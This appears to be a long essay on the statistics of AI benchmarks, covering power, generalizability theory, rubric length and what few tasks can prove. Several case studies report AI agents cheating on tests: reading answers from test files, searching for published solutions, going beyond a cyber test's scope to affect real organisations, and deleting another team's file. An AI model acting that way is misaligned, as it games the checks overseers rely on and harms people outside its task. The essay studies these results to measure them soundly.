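Low power makes real differences easy to miss and exaggerates the ones that a test does find. With 20 tasks and Miller's variance of 1/9, the standard error of a difference is about 7.5 points, so only observed gaps above 14.6 points are significant. If one system is truly better by 5 points, the observed gap can be significant only when chance makes it almost three times as large as the true one.

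In the next table, observed gaps are assumed to follow a bell curve centred on the true difference. The last column is the average observed gap among significant results that favour the better system.

| Tasks | True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 points | 10% | 18 points |
| 20 | 10 points | 27% | 19 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 80% | 24 points |
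| 240 | 5 points | 64% | 6 points |

With 20 tasks, the average observed gap among significant results is almost the same whether the true difference is 5 or 10 points. The size of a significant result is therefore a poor guide to the size of the true difference when power is low. In the first row, about 4% of the significant results would favour the worse system.

Selecting results for their significance exaggerates the differences between systems, as when a developer publishes only the significant comparisons. Choosing the top-scoring system from a long list has a similar effect, since the winner was probably lucky as well as good. Reporting every comparison with its interval avoids the first problem, because lucky and disappointing results balance out on average. Testing the chosen system again on new tasks addresses the second, whereas more runs on the old tasks would keep any advantage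 it got from the choice of tasks.

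## Dividing effort among tasks, criteria, runs and graders

An evaluator with money left over could write more tasks, add criteria, run each system again or use a second grader. *Generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing, predicts how much each would help. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out the theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and most later studies also cite Robert Brennan's textbook *Generalizability Theory* (2001).

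### Splitting scores into components

The evaluator first runs a pilot in which all systems attempt the same tasks and several graders grade every answer. From these scores, the evaluator estimates a *variance component* for each source of variation, such as tasks or graders. The evaluator then puts the components into a formula to calculate the error for other numbers of tasks, graders and runs. Schools use this method to measure students, and the same mathematics applies to measuring AI systems.

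When the same graders score all systems on the same tasks, the effects of task difficulty and grader strictness cancel out of a comparison between systems, but *interactions* don't. The system–task interaction is the tendency of particular systems to do unusually well or badly on particular tasks, and the system–grader interaction is the tendency of particular graders to favour particular systems.

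Suppose a pilot gives these components, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Source of variation | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Systems (true differences) | 36 | 6.0 |
| System–task interaction | 80 | 8.9 |
| System–grader interaction | 2 | 1.4 |
| System–task–grader interaction | 20 | 4.5 |
| Runs of one system on one task | 40 | 6.3 |

Each component is divided by the number of independent draws that the design averages over. With *t* tasks, *g* graders and *r* runs per task, the error variance of a system's average is

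$$\sigma^2_{\text{error}} = \frac{80}{t} + \frac{2}{g} + \frac{20}{tg} + \frac{40}{tr}$$

For 20 tasks, one grader and one run, the error variance is 4 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 9. The difference between two systems' scores has twice that variance, so its standard error is √18, or 4.2 points. The *generalizability coefficient*, a form of reliability, is the true variance between systems divided by the sum of true and error variance. Here it is 36/(36 + 9) = 0.80, a common target in educational testing.

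| Design | Error variance | Standard error of a difference | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks, 1 grader, 1 run | 9.0 | 4.2 points | 0.80 |
| Twice the tasks | 5.5 | 3.3 points | 0.87 |
| Twice the graders | 7.5 | 3.9 points | 0.83 |
| Twice the runs | 8.0 | 4.0 points | 0.82 |

Doubling the number of tasks reduces the error variance most, because it halves every term except the system–grader interaction, but it also costs the most. At PaperBench's prices of about $400 per run and $66 per grading, a second grader would add 14% to the cost of an evaluation and reduce the error variance by 17%. Spending the same money on extra tasks would reduce it by about 10%, even if writing them were free. Once there are two graders, extra tasks would reduce the variance more than a third grader for the same money.

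These results depend on the assumed variance components. If the system–grader variance were 8 instead of 2, the error variance would start at 15. Doubling the tasks would lower it to 11.5, and doubling the graders would lower it to 10.5.

The formula also applies only to comparisons between systems. Testing whether one system scores above a fixed standard requires accounting for variance in task difficulty and grader strictness. If these variances are 160 and 9, they add 160/20 + 9 = 17 to the error variance, and the standard error of a single system's score rises from 3.0 to 5.1 points.

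### Long tasks in schools, the military and medicine

Around 1990, several American states began trying practical tasks in place of multiple-choice questions. In *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993) found that examiners agreed very well on the grades, contrary to critics' fears, and that the choice of tasks made the scores unreliable.

They analysed five sets of data. In one, pupils did experiments, such as finding out which of three paper towels holds the most water. In the two military sets, retired non-commissioned officers watched sailors work in a ship's engine room and Marines do a rifleman's tasks, such as setting up a telephone or marking out a helicopter landing zone.

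| Test | People | Share of variance from person–task interaction | Reliability with one task | Tasks needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science experiments | 50 | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics | 105 | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science test | 120 | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy engine room | 26 | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 150 | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The last column follows roughly from the one before it, because reaching a reliability of 0.80 takes 4(1 − *R*)/*R* tasks if one task has reliability *R*. (For the Marines, the rounded 0.12 gives 29 instead of 35.) The components for examiners were zero or negligible in all five sets, and Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained examiner may be enough.

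The Marine tasks were scored much like a rubric. Each task had 1 to 36 steps, the examiners marked every step right or wrong, and the score was the share of steps done correctly. About 35 tasks were still needed, even with so many steps marked.

Pupils' results still varied considerably from box to box when they worked out the contents of six sealed "mystery boxes", even though these tasks were more alike than the ones reformers had criticized as too dissimilar. Making tasks more alike would also make them less representative of the subject.

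A second, stronger objection is that when each person does each task once, a bad day can't be distinguished from a weakness at that task. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, which revisits the 1993 findings, credits this point to Cronbach and others. The original data include a small test of it, in which 26 pupils did two experiments in both May and October. The person–task interaction accounted for 32% of the variance, and another 59% came from pupils who did better at one experiment in May and at the other in October. Retesting pupils takes another day, and they remember some of their first attempt. An AI system can usually start again with no memory of earlier runs, so repeated runs are an easy way to separate a bad run from a weakness at the task.

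In *The assessment of professional competence*, van der Vleuten, Schuwirth and colleagues (2010) review decades of research from medical schools, which also found that a candidate's performance on one case poorly predicted performance on the next, even within one specialty. They estimate that minimally reliable scores take at least three to four hours of testing.

Much of this research concerns the *objective structured clinical examination*, in which students move between stations and examine a patient or interpret an X-ray at each. Results vary a lot:

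- *A generalizability study of the medical judgment vignettes interview* had two judges score 29 applicants on three scenarios. The person–scenario interaction accounted for 51% of the variance and the judges for almost none. Reliability was 0.70.
- *Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* tested 13 trainee surgeons at eight stations and also reached 0.70. Passing 0.80 would take 14 stations.
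- Trejo-Mejía, Sánchez-Mendiola and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability analysis of the objective structured clinical examination using generalizability theory*, tested 278 students in Mexico at 18 stations each and report a coefficient of 0.93. Their published components don't support it. With a variance of 17.7 between students and 187.4 for the student–station interaction and remaining error, the usual formula gives 17.7/(17.7 + 187.4/18), or 0.63. Reaching 0.80 would take about 42 stations, or more than four hours at six minutes each.

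The Mexican team also cites a meta-analysis with an average coefficient of 0.49, which makes 0.63 the more believable figure. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability of Objective Structured Clinical Examination Scores* (Brannick, Erol-Korkmaz and Prewett, 2011) likewise concludes that overall scores are often not very reliable.

The number of tasks needed also depends on what the criteria measure. Brannick and colleagues found that scores for interpersonal skills were more consistent within a station than scores for clinical skills, but less consistent across stations. In *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* (Konca and Mehler, 2026), university students researched questions online, such as whether mobile phone masts are a health risk, and wrote answers. Scores for general qualities of the answers, such as coherence and the use of sources, would need four tasks to reach a reliability of 0.70.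 Scores for factual correctness would need about 22, because 64% of their variance came from the student–task interaction and only 8% from stable differences between students. These figures are rough because only 136 students had valid scores on two tasks, but the gap between them is large.

### When AI systems do the grading

Two recent studies apply the theory to automated grading, though they still measure students. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had two people and seven language models score 120 texts by 30 learners of Chinese. With two graders and two tasks of each type (telling a story and answering an email), reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. A second grader improved reliability noticeably, but a third added little.

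In their study, two human graders' scores on a single email task correlated at 0.85, and two model graders' scores at 0.65. Treating the task as a sample from many similar ones lowers these coefficients to 0.54 and 0.29. A benchmark that reports only how well its graders agree on the same answers also leaves out the error that comes from the choice of tasks.

*Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (Gui, 2026) used 24 versions of an automated grader to score two essays by each of 300 candidates. The versions differed in how they represented the text and how they turned it into a score. Less than 0.5% of the variance came from some versions being stricter than others, but the versions disagreed a lot about individual candidates. Based on Gui's variance components, a single version would have a reliability of only about 0.44, compared with 0.77 for the average of all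 24. Two graders are therefore not interchangeable just because their average scores are nearly identical.

More than half of the error remaining after averaging the 24 versions comes from the person–task interaction, which accounted for only 9.6% of the original variance. Averaging over versions reduced most of the other components, but this one was only halved because there were just two essays. Adding two more essays would raise the reliability to about 0.84.

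### When AI systems are the thing measured

Few studies of this kind exist. The most detailed, *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), analysed 350,000 grades that nine language models gave to 42 AI systems. The systems were 14 models with three sets of instructions each. They answered questions from three public benchmarks and from a fourth set that Anand selected because systems' scores on it differed widely. The questions were short, so the variance components may not hold for tasks that take hours.

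| Component (squared points on a scale from 0 to 5) | MT-Bench | Selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | 0.044 | 0.456 |
| System–question interaction | 0.286 | 0.474 |
| System–question–grader interaction | 0.267 | 0.683 |

On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the variance from the system–question interaction is 6.5 times the variance between systems, slightly more than the ratio in the 1993 science experiments. The interaction presumably also includes some randomness in the systems' answers, because Anand repeated the grading three times but had most systems answer each question only once.

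These graders mattered a great deal, unlike the examiners in schools. The system–grader interaction is about 0.029 on MT-Bench and doesn't shrink as questions are added. With 30 questions and one grader, it makes up more than half of the error variance. By Anand's formula, doubling the questions would raise reliability from 0.46 to 0.52, while adding a second grader instead would raise it to 0.59. With one grader, reliability could not exceed 0.60 even with unlimited questions.

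That ceiling depends on the graders and the grading method. The nine graders include an outdated model and a deliberately weak one, and the ceiling rises to 0.80 with only the six current-generation models. It is 0.99 when graders choose the better of two answers instead of giving scores, although a system then wins 8.6 percentage points more often if its answer comes first. A second grader also has to be a different model, because running the same model through another provider produced at most 5% of the disagreement between distinct models.

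Anand also calculates how best to allocate a fixed number of grading requests. On MT-Bench, the best use of 120 requests is to have four graders each grade answers to the same 30 questions once. Grading an answer twice with the same model was never worthwhile. The calculation counts only grading requests, not the cost of writing questions and generating answers. When tasks are expensive to write and run, adding graders becomes more attractive relative to adding tasks, as in the PaperBench example above.

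*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) breaks down the uncertainty in an average score, rather than in a comparison of systems. On 141 answers from a safety test, differences between three graders accounted for 44% of the uncertainty, differences among answers within a category for 21%, and the answer–grader interaction for 17%. On MMLU, where an answer key replaces the grader, differences among questions within a subject accounted for 72%. A grader's general strictness would cancel out in a comparison of systems, so the 44% figure overstates how much differences between graders matter for ranking them.

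Returns diminish quickly in Messing's projections. Using three wordings of the grading prompt and three graders would cut the standard error on the safety test by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the error by only another 5%.

Pilots usually include few systems, which makes reliability hard to estimate. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested at most six models on four safety benchmarks. The model–benchmark interaction accounted for about 59% of the random variance, and the estimated reliability was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. The number of models limits how well the variance components can be separated, so *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) checks its estimates against simulated data with the same number of models.

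The standard error of a difference between systems is easier to estimate than reliability, which also depends on the variance between systems. Five systems on 20 tasks give four degrees of freedom for estimating that variance, but 4 × 19 = 76 for the interaction between systems and tasks. In Anand's data, the smallest detectable difference was uncertain by about 7%, while the variance between systems was uncertain by more than 100%. An evaluator planning a benchmark should therefore rely on the predicted standard error of a difference and treat targets such as "reliability of 0.80" with caution.

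How far the educational findings apply depends partly on which systems are tested. Reliability rises when the systems differ widely in ability, so a test that easily separates a 2024 model from a 2026 one may not separate two current ones. When Anand kept only ten leading models, the systems' share of the variance fell from 4.5% to 2.8% on MT-Bench and from 16.6% to 1.9% on the selected questions. The number 23 from the paper-towel experiments therefore does not indicate how many tasks an AI benchmark needs.

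The large interaction between model and task probably carries over to long tasks. On the consulting benchmark, o3 and Claude had similar acceptance rates but almost never succeeded on the same task. Some of this difference is luck in single runs, and only repeated runs on every task could show how much.

### The cheapest number of criteria

Generalizability theory can also determine how long a rubric should be. Let a task cost *C* however long its rubric is, and let each criterion add *c*. A budget *B* then pays for *n* = *B*/(*C* + *cm*) tasks with *m* criteria each. If grades within a task have correlation ρ, the variance of the average, derived earlier with the design effect, is

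$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right]$$

Substituting for *n* and multiplying out gives

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{B}\left[C\rho + c(1-\rho) + c\rho\,m + \frac{C(1-\rho)}{m}\right]$$

The first two terms don't depend on *m*. The third rises with *m*, because money spent on criteria no longer buys tasks. The fourth falls, because each task yields more information. The sum is smallest where the derivative, *cρ* − *C*(1 − ρ)/*m*², is zero:

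$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

The budget has dropped out. An evaluator with twice the money should buy twice the tasks and leave the rubrics at the same length.

At PaperBench's prices, grading costs about 16 cents per criterion, and the best length is about 100 criteria at ρ = 0.2 and 220 at ρ = 0.05. At 0.066, the rough estimate from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores, it is about 190. The actual rubrics are longer than any of these, but the next table shows that the excess costs little. It gives the extra budget that each length needs to match the precision of the best one:

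| Criteria per task | Extra budget at ρ = 0.2 | Extra budget at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 147% |
| 20 | 12% | 66% |
| 50 | 2% | 19% |
| 100 | 0% | 5% |
| 200 | 2% | 0% |
| 416 | 9% | 3% |

When a run costs $400, a very short rubric wastes more than a very long one. The best length falls when runs are cheaper. At Chen and colleagues' 2026 prices of $33 per run and $42 per grading, it is about 36 criteria at ρ = 0.2 and 79 at ρ = 0.05.

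The formula assumes that criteria are interchangeable, but experts tend to write the most important requirements first, and later ones overlap with them more. This favours somewhat shorter rubrics. When two systems are compared, ρ should be the correlation between the differences in their grades, which may not equal the correlation between either system's grades.

### Counting the experts' time

So far the calculation has treated rubrics as free to write. Suppose that 416 criteria take an expert 40 hours at $100 an hour, and that the time is proportional to the number of criteria. Writing a criterion then costs $9.60, about 60 times as much as grading it once. Since the benchmark's makers pay for the writing once and for running and grading at every attempt, the best length depends on how many systems will attempt each task:

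| Systems, one run each | Best length at ρ = 0.2 | Best length at ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 28 |
| 30 | 58 | 126 |
| 300 | 92 | 200 |

A company that writes a private test to decide on one purchase should keep its rubrics short, while a public benchmark that hundreds of systems will attempt can justify much longer ones. The best lengths for a single system also depend on how experts spend their time. If they spend half of the 40 hours understanding the paper, regardless of rubric length, the best lengths rise from 13 and 28 to 44 and 96.

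Expert time may also be limited regardless of budget. The effort spent writing PaperBench's 8,316 criteria could in principle have produced 83 rubrics of 100 criteria each. At ρ = 0.2, that would have halved the standard error. But running and grading one pass through 83 papers would have cost about $34,500 instead of $9,300, and the team would have needed about four times as many suitable papers and cooperative authors.

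### Criteria for coverage

A criterion can be worth writing even if it adds nothing to precision. The formula treats the rubric as a random sample of everything that matters, so it doesn't account for a requirement that the expert forgot. If the rubric for the bakery plan didn't mention the ban on baking, the plan would get full marks in every run and from every grader. When missing one requirement would make the work useless, the rubric needs to include that requirement, however long the rubric gets. The rubric also needs to include every essential criterion when the work must meet all of them to pass, because the list then defines success instead of sampling from it.

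Choosing criteria for their reliability alone could make a benchmark worse. In Konca and Mehler's data, an evaluator who kept only the criteria that gave stable scores would keep coherence and drop factual correctness. Longer answers also scored higher on the general qualities (a correlation of 0.39), while length had almost no relation to factual correctness. Anand found that answer length explained 13% to 17% of the differences between AI systems on the public benchmarks. A rubric of such criteria could rank systems consistently with few tasks, but partly by the length of their answers.

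## Which claims a small set of tasks can support

The number of tasks an evaluation needs depends on the claim it is meant to support. A single success can prove that a system is able to do something, but 20 failures in a row don't prove that it can't.

### What one success proves

In Ember-0, a test by the robotics company XDOF, AI models control a real two-armed robot. *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (量子位, 2026) reports that no model had unfolded a T-shirt in 143 valid trials before OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in November 2026. That success showed that a language model could do it, regardless of how many earlier attempts had failed.

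Even a very small test can also prove that a model sometimes behaves badly. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, which is enough to prove that each of them sometimes cheats.

A claim about how often something happens needs much more evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes 43 runs in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of them (21%, Wilson interval 11% to 35%), the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This estimate covers only one kind of challenge, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off, so it can't be used as a general rate of such behaviour.

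The success also has to be genuine. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. Without any instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% when passes that involved cheating were not counted. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from files in the testing system. Grader mistakes can also create false successes. Because a claim that something is possible rests on very few attempts, an expert can usually read them in full.

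### What a row of failures proves

Suppose a system would succeed on a share θ of all tasks of some kind. The chance that it fails *n* independent tasks in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper bound on θ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 tasks, this gives 1 − 0.861, or 13.9%. With a true rate above 13.9%, a system would fail all 20 tasks less than 5% of the time. This is a one-sided 95% bound, because it only limits how high the rate could be. The same calculation gives a lower bound for a system that succeeds every time:

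| Independent tasks | All failed: true rate at most | All passed: true rate at least |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 74.1% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 86.1% |
| 70 | 4.2% | 95.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 99.0% |

A system that has failed all 20 tasks might still succeed on one in eight other tasks. If success depends mainly on the task, even 100 failed runs, five per task, would hardly lower the upper limit on its success rate for other tasks.

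The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test, and only to the way the system attempted them. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that language models mostly failed to operate robots when the models had to control the joints directly, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they could supervise a pretrained controller or use simple orientation tools. More trials of direct joint control would not have revealed this. Before claiming that a system can't do a task, an evaluator therefore has to make a serious effort to get it to succeed, with good tools, several kinds of instructions and enough time.

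An upper bound on the success rate of current systems doesn't apply to later ones. If the 143 failed attempts to unfold a T-shirt had been independent, they would have put an upper bound of about 2% on the average success rate of the earlier models that made them, but no bound on the success rate of GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 makes two different arguments about what the model cannot do. On cybersecurity, Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities". The strength of this evidence depends on how many chances the model had and how hard the testers tried. On biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic points to specific weaknesses, which it had already considered disqualifying in an earlier model, and argues that they limit the model's ability to replace scarce experts. This second argument is stronger than a count of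 failures because a known weakness also predicts failure on other tasks that need the same skill. But it no longer holds if a newer model overcomes the weakness or a person supplies the missing skill.

### Reaching a stated level

To claim that a system succeeds on at least 90% of tasks, an evaluator needs a lower confidence bound above 90%. That takes 29 passes in a row, or 45 passes in 46 tasks if the system fails once, so passing 20 out of 20 isn't enough. Fifteen passes in 20 tasks are enough to support the more modest claim that a system succeeds more than half the time.

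These numbers are for tasks graded pass or fail. With partial credit, the evaluator can instead use an interval for the average score, and the whole interval has to lie above the stated level. Claims about a level are usually harder to support than comparisons, because the effect of task difficulty doesn't cancel out.

### Comparisons and categories

A claim that one system beats another requires both systems' scores on every task, and it has to specify which measure is being compared. On the consulting benchmark, o3 beat Claude Opus 4.6 on the strict score but not on the acceptance rate. Calling a system the best of 20 is a much stronger claim, because it involves comparing that system with 19 others.

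In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) compare programs that audit AI agents for failures and unnecessary permissions. They sensibly publish all 138 recorded comparisons, with a 95% interval for each, and don't declare a winner where the data can't show one. They don't correct for the number of comparisons, so a reader who picks out a single favourable result should apply a correction before relying on it.

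Categories within a benchmark cause more trouble, because each has only a fraction of the tasks. Asthana and colleagues divide their 70 consulting tasks into five categories. For o3's average strict score of 61.4, they give an interval from 55.2 to 67.5, which implies that its scores on single tasks had a standard deviation of about 26 points. If the scores vary as much within each category, the margins of error are:

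| Category | Tasks | Margin for o3's average |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 70 | ±6 points |
| Finding the relevant facts in cluttered files | 18 | ±13 points |
| Following an elaborate format | 18 | ±13 points |
| Using only permitted sources | 13 | ±16 points |
| Breaking a problem into unstated parts | 13 | ±16 points |
| Work that one small error makes useless | 8 | ±22 points |

The other two systems' scores vary more because the veto rule set many of them to zero. Those zeros alone imply standard deviations of at least 32 points for Claude and 34 for Gemini.

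Gemini led Claude by 55 points on tasks with an elaborate format. The standard error is about 11 points (ignoring pairing), so the lead is almost certainly real, even after correcting for all 15 comparisons between systems within categories. Its size is uncertain, though, with an interval from about 33 to 78 points. On tasks with unstated parts, Claude led o3 by 18 points, with an interval from about −6 to 42. Pairing might narrow that interval, but without the scores for each task, the lead is only a reason to investigate.

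The lowest score among five categories will also usually understate the system's ability in that category, because bad luck often contributes to the lowest score. A developer who suspects a weakness can write 20 new tasks of that kind and test the system on them, which takes far less work than enlarging every category.

### Rising scores

Evaluators can claim that scores are rising only if the tasks, grading and working conditions are the same at both dates. 量子位 reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 19.6% over 16 tasks on Ember-0, and that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 41.2% two months later. Ember-0's protocol calls for 30 runs of each task. With that many runs, the standard error of the difference from chance variation between runs is at most 2.9 points, so the newer model is clearly better on these tasks.

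It is probably better on similar tasks too. If the improvement had a standard deviation of 33 points across tasks, as in Miller's example, the interval for the average improvement would run from about 4 to 39 points. That excludes zero but is too wide to show whether progress was slow or very fast.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) follows five robot benchmarks and counts the tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. The share of tasks meeting that threshold rose from 17% to 25% in a year, then to 43% in the next three months. Using the same benchmarks throughout avoids the most obvious source of error, a change in the mix of tasks. Following only the best system introduces a smaller one, because the highest of many uncertain scores tends to rise as more systems enter, even if none is better than the earlier ones. The final rise of 18 percentage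 points is probably too large for this effect to be the main cause.

Playground also projects, from three months of data, that the best system will finish nine in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading benchmark within a year if the recent pace holds. By Playground's index, robot capabilities grew about ninefold in those three months, which would compound to more than 6,500-fold in a year. If the true factor were five instead of nine, the yearly growth would be 625-fold. The data support the claim that scores have risen quickly much better than they support any particular forecast.

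### Ten tasks for a humanoid robot

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a test with few tasks and many runs. Language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks, such as playing a melody on a toy piano, moving a box to a shelf and loading a dishwasher. Each model first practises each task five times and may keep only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task ten times, in a new room with a different layout each time.

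GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7. Astra's failed runs earned about 26 points on average and Fable's about 25, so Astra leads Fable almost entirely because it succeeded in more runs.

The published results for single tasks show that Astra's successes were very uneven:

| Tasks | Astra's successes |
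|---|---|
| Toy piano, abacus, conveyor, navigation | 10 out of 10 on each |
| Chess, box to shelf, dishwasher, pour-over coffee, watering plants | 21 out of 50 together |
| Laundry | 0 out of 10 |

This is enough to estimate the uncertainty in the 61%. The success rates on the ten tasks have a standard deviation between 36 and 47 percentage points, no matter how the 21 successes are divided among the five tasks in the middle row.

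| Assumption | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 independent runs | 4.9 points | 51% to 71% |
| Same ten tasks and same notes, new rooms | at most 3.5 points | 54% to 68% |
| New tasks of the same kind | 11 to 15 points | 35% to 87%, or wider |

So the test doesn't establish that Astra would succeed at more than half of such tasks. Even the second row doesn't account for differences in the notes Astra might write. All ten runs of a task start from a copy of the same notes, so a bad idea in the notes can spoil all ten. If Astra practised again and wrote different notes, its score on these tasks could change by more than you would expect from the figure of 3.5 points. Repeating the practice as well as the final runs would measure this variation.

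Astra leads Fable by 18 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is at most 5.6 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the lead on these ten tasks with these notes. Whether the lead would carry over to other tasks depends on how it is spread across these ones. No model loaded any laundry and every model succeeded at navigation, so the lead comes from the other eight tasks. If Astra was ahead by two or three successes on each of them, the standard error across tasks would be about 3 points. If the lead came entirely from two tasks, with nine more successes on each, the standard error would be 12 points and the lead would not be significant. Fable and Sol, with 43 and 41 successes, are too close to rank even on these ten tasks.

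Each model failed the laundry task in all ten of its runs, which puts an upper bound of 26% on its success rate at that task. The nine models failed 90 times in total, which would limit their average success rate to about 3% if the runs were independent. This is good evidence that current models rarely complete the laundry task in this set-up. Five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 runs, so at least one model can put a dish there, but none does so reliably.

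### Cheating in 25 scenarios

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios take place in 11 environments, and the testers run each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams and deleted a large file that another team was still using.

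GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least of the 20 models, in 0.8% of runs, followed by three other OpenAI models. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Faisal gives an interval from 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5, so the standard error of that rate is about 1.7 percentage points.

The 47-point gap between Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 is statistically significant under any reasonable analysis. Grok averages near 50% on 25 scenarios, so its standard error can't exceed about 10 points, and the gap is at least 4.5 standard errors. It remains significant after a correction for all 190 possible pairs of models. If scenarios in the same environment were so similar that the 25 counted as only 11 independent ones, the gap would still be about three standard errors.

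The order at the top is much less certain. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 0.8%. GPT-6.2 Sol would reach its 1.1% by cheating in a little over a quarter of its runs in that scenario, so a handful of runs could account for the difference between the two models. If Astra cheated in only one scenario, the standard error of its 3.3-point lead over Opus 5.5 would be about 1.9 points without pairing, and the lead would fall just short of significance.

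The models in the middle and at the bottom of the table can't be ranked by their averages alone. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, ten points more than Opus 5.5, but the standard error of its score could be as high as 7 points. The 12-point difference between Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash is significant only if the differences between their scores on each scenario have a standard deviation below about 29 points.

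A low average is also weak evidence about situations outside the test. Even if Astra cheated in only one of the 25 scenarios, a one-sided 95% bound allows for some cheating in up to 18% of similar scenarios. A company that wants to give an agent access to its systems should consider both that figure and the 0.8%.

### Hand-picked tasks

The calculations for new tasks and scenarios assume that the ones in the test are a random sample. But experts chose them because they were interesting, difficult or easy to grade, so an interval for a wider population may not mean anything. Bowyer and colleagues raise a related problem, arguing that results from different sub-tasks of a large benchmark can't count as draws from one distribution and that evaluators should analyse each sub-task separately.

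The consulting benchmark shows how much the choice of tasks can affect results. Its makers put traps in the input files because they thought clean files would make professional work look too easy. They may be right, but the acceptance rate of 13% to 16% describes assignments with about that many traps. The rate would probably be higher for a firm with tidier files, and confidence intervals don't account for that difference.

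In *CatchBench*, Zhao and colleagues report a flaw in their own test for identifying an AI agent's unnecessary permissions. In one of the six data sources, the permission the agent needs always comes first in the list, so a rule based only on position finds all 510 unnecessary permissions with no false alarms. That perfect score reflects how the data was assembled, and more data from the same source would narrow the confidence interval around the score without fixing the flaw.

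One reply is that the interval still gives a minimum for the uncertainty, since it describes how much the result could vary if the same people wrote more tasks in the same way. If even that interval is too wide to support a claim, doubts about how the tasks were selected only weaken the claim further. This reply works well against weak claims, such as Astra's lead over Sol in the cheating test, but it doesn't justify relying on a narrow interval.

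A second reply is that leaving out the interval doesn't avoid the assumption, because anyone who chooses a model for their own work based on its score on 25 scenarios is already generalising from them.

Evaluators can also make the assumption more realistic by listing all the suitable tasks they know of and drawing from the list at random. When they can't, they can report each type of task separately and let readers weight the types by their own needs. For example, a household that only wants a robot to carry and put away objects should look at the three tasks of that kind in the humanoid test. Astra succeeded in 61% of runs overall but in at most half of the runs on those three tasks, since it loaded no laundry and at most five dishes.

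A small set of tasks may not be representative, and this objection is strongest against claims about how well a system performs overall. It is weaker against comparisons of systems on the same tasks, because an unusually hard selection lowers every system's score. The selection can still bias a comparison, since a test full of traps favours whichever system is best at noticing them. Claims that a system can do something don't need a representative sample.

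### What a report should disclose

Readers can check most of these claims themselves if the evaluator publishes enough. They need five things.

- **The tasks.** The report should say where the tasks came from, who chose them, which ones the evaluator rejected and which ones share files or environments. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. That is a good reason, but it prevents readers from judging whether the scenarios resemble their own work. A few retired scenarios and a short description of the rest would help.
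- **The runs.** Besides the number of runs per task, readers need to know what the runs have in common, such as the notes in the humanoid test, and which runs the evaluator discarded. Tools, time limits and instructions matter too. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest warning reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%.
- **The criteria.** The report should include the rubrics with their weights, the rule that turns grades into a score, and the score of an empty answer.
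- **The scores per task.** These matter most for the statistics. A table with ten rows and nine columns would show whether Astra's lead in the humanoid test depends on two tasks. Zhao and colleagues go further and release every prediction, so anyone can recalculate their rankings without running a model. They also state which source of variation each interval covers, and which comparisons they fixed only after seeing scores.
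- **The checks on the graders.** The report should say how many tasks experts regraded, how they chose the answers, and how often the grader wrongly passed or failed each system's work. It should also say how the evaluator looked for cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspection and model graders can be unreliable at this. He instead plants loopholes in the tasks that a program can monitor, so that it can tell automatically when a system has used one.
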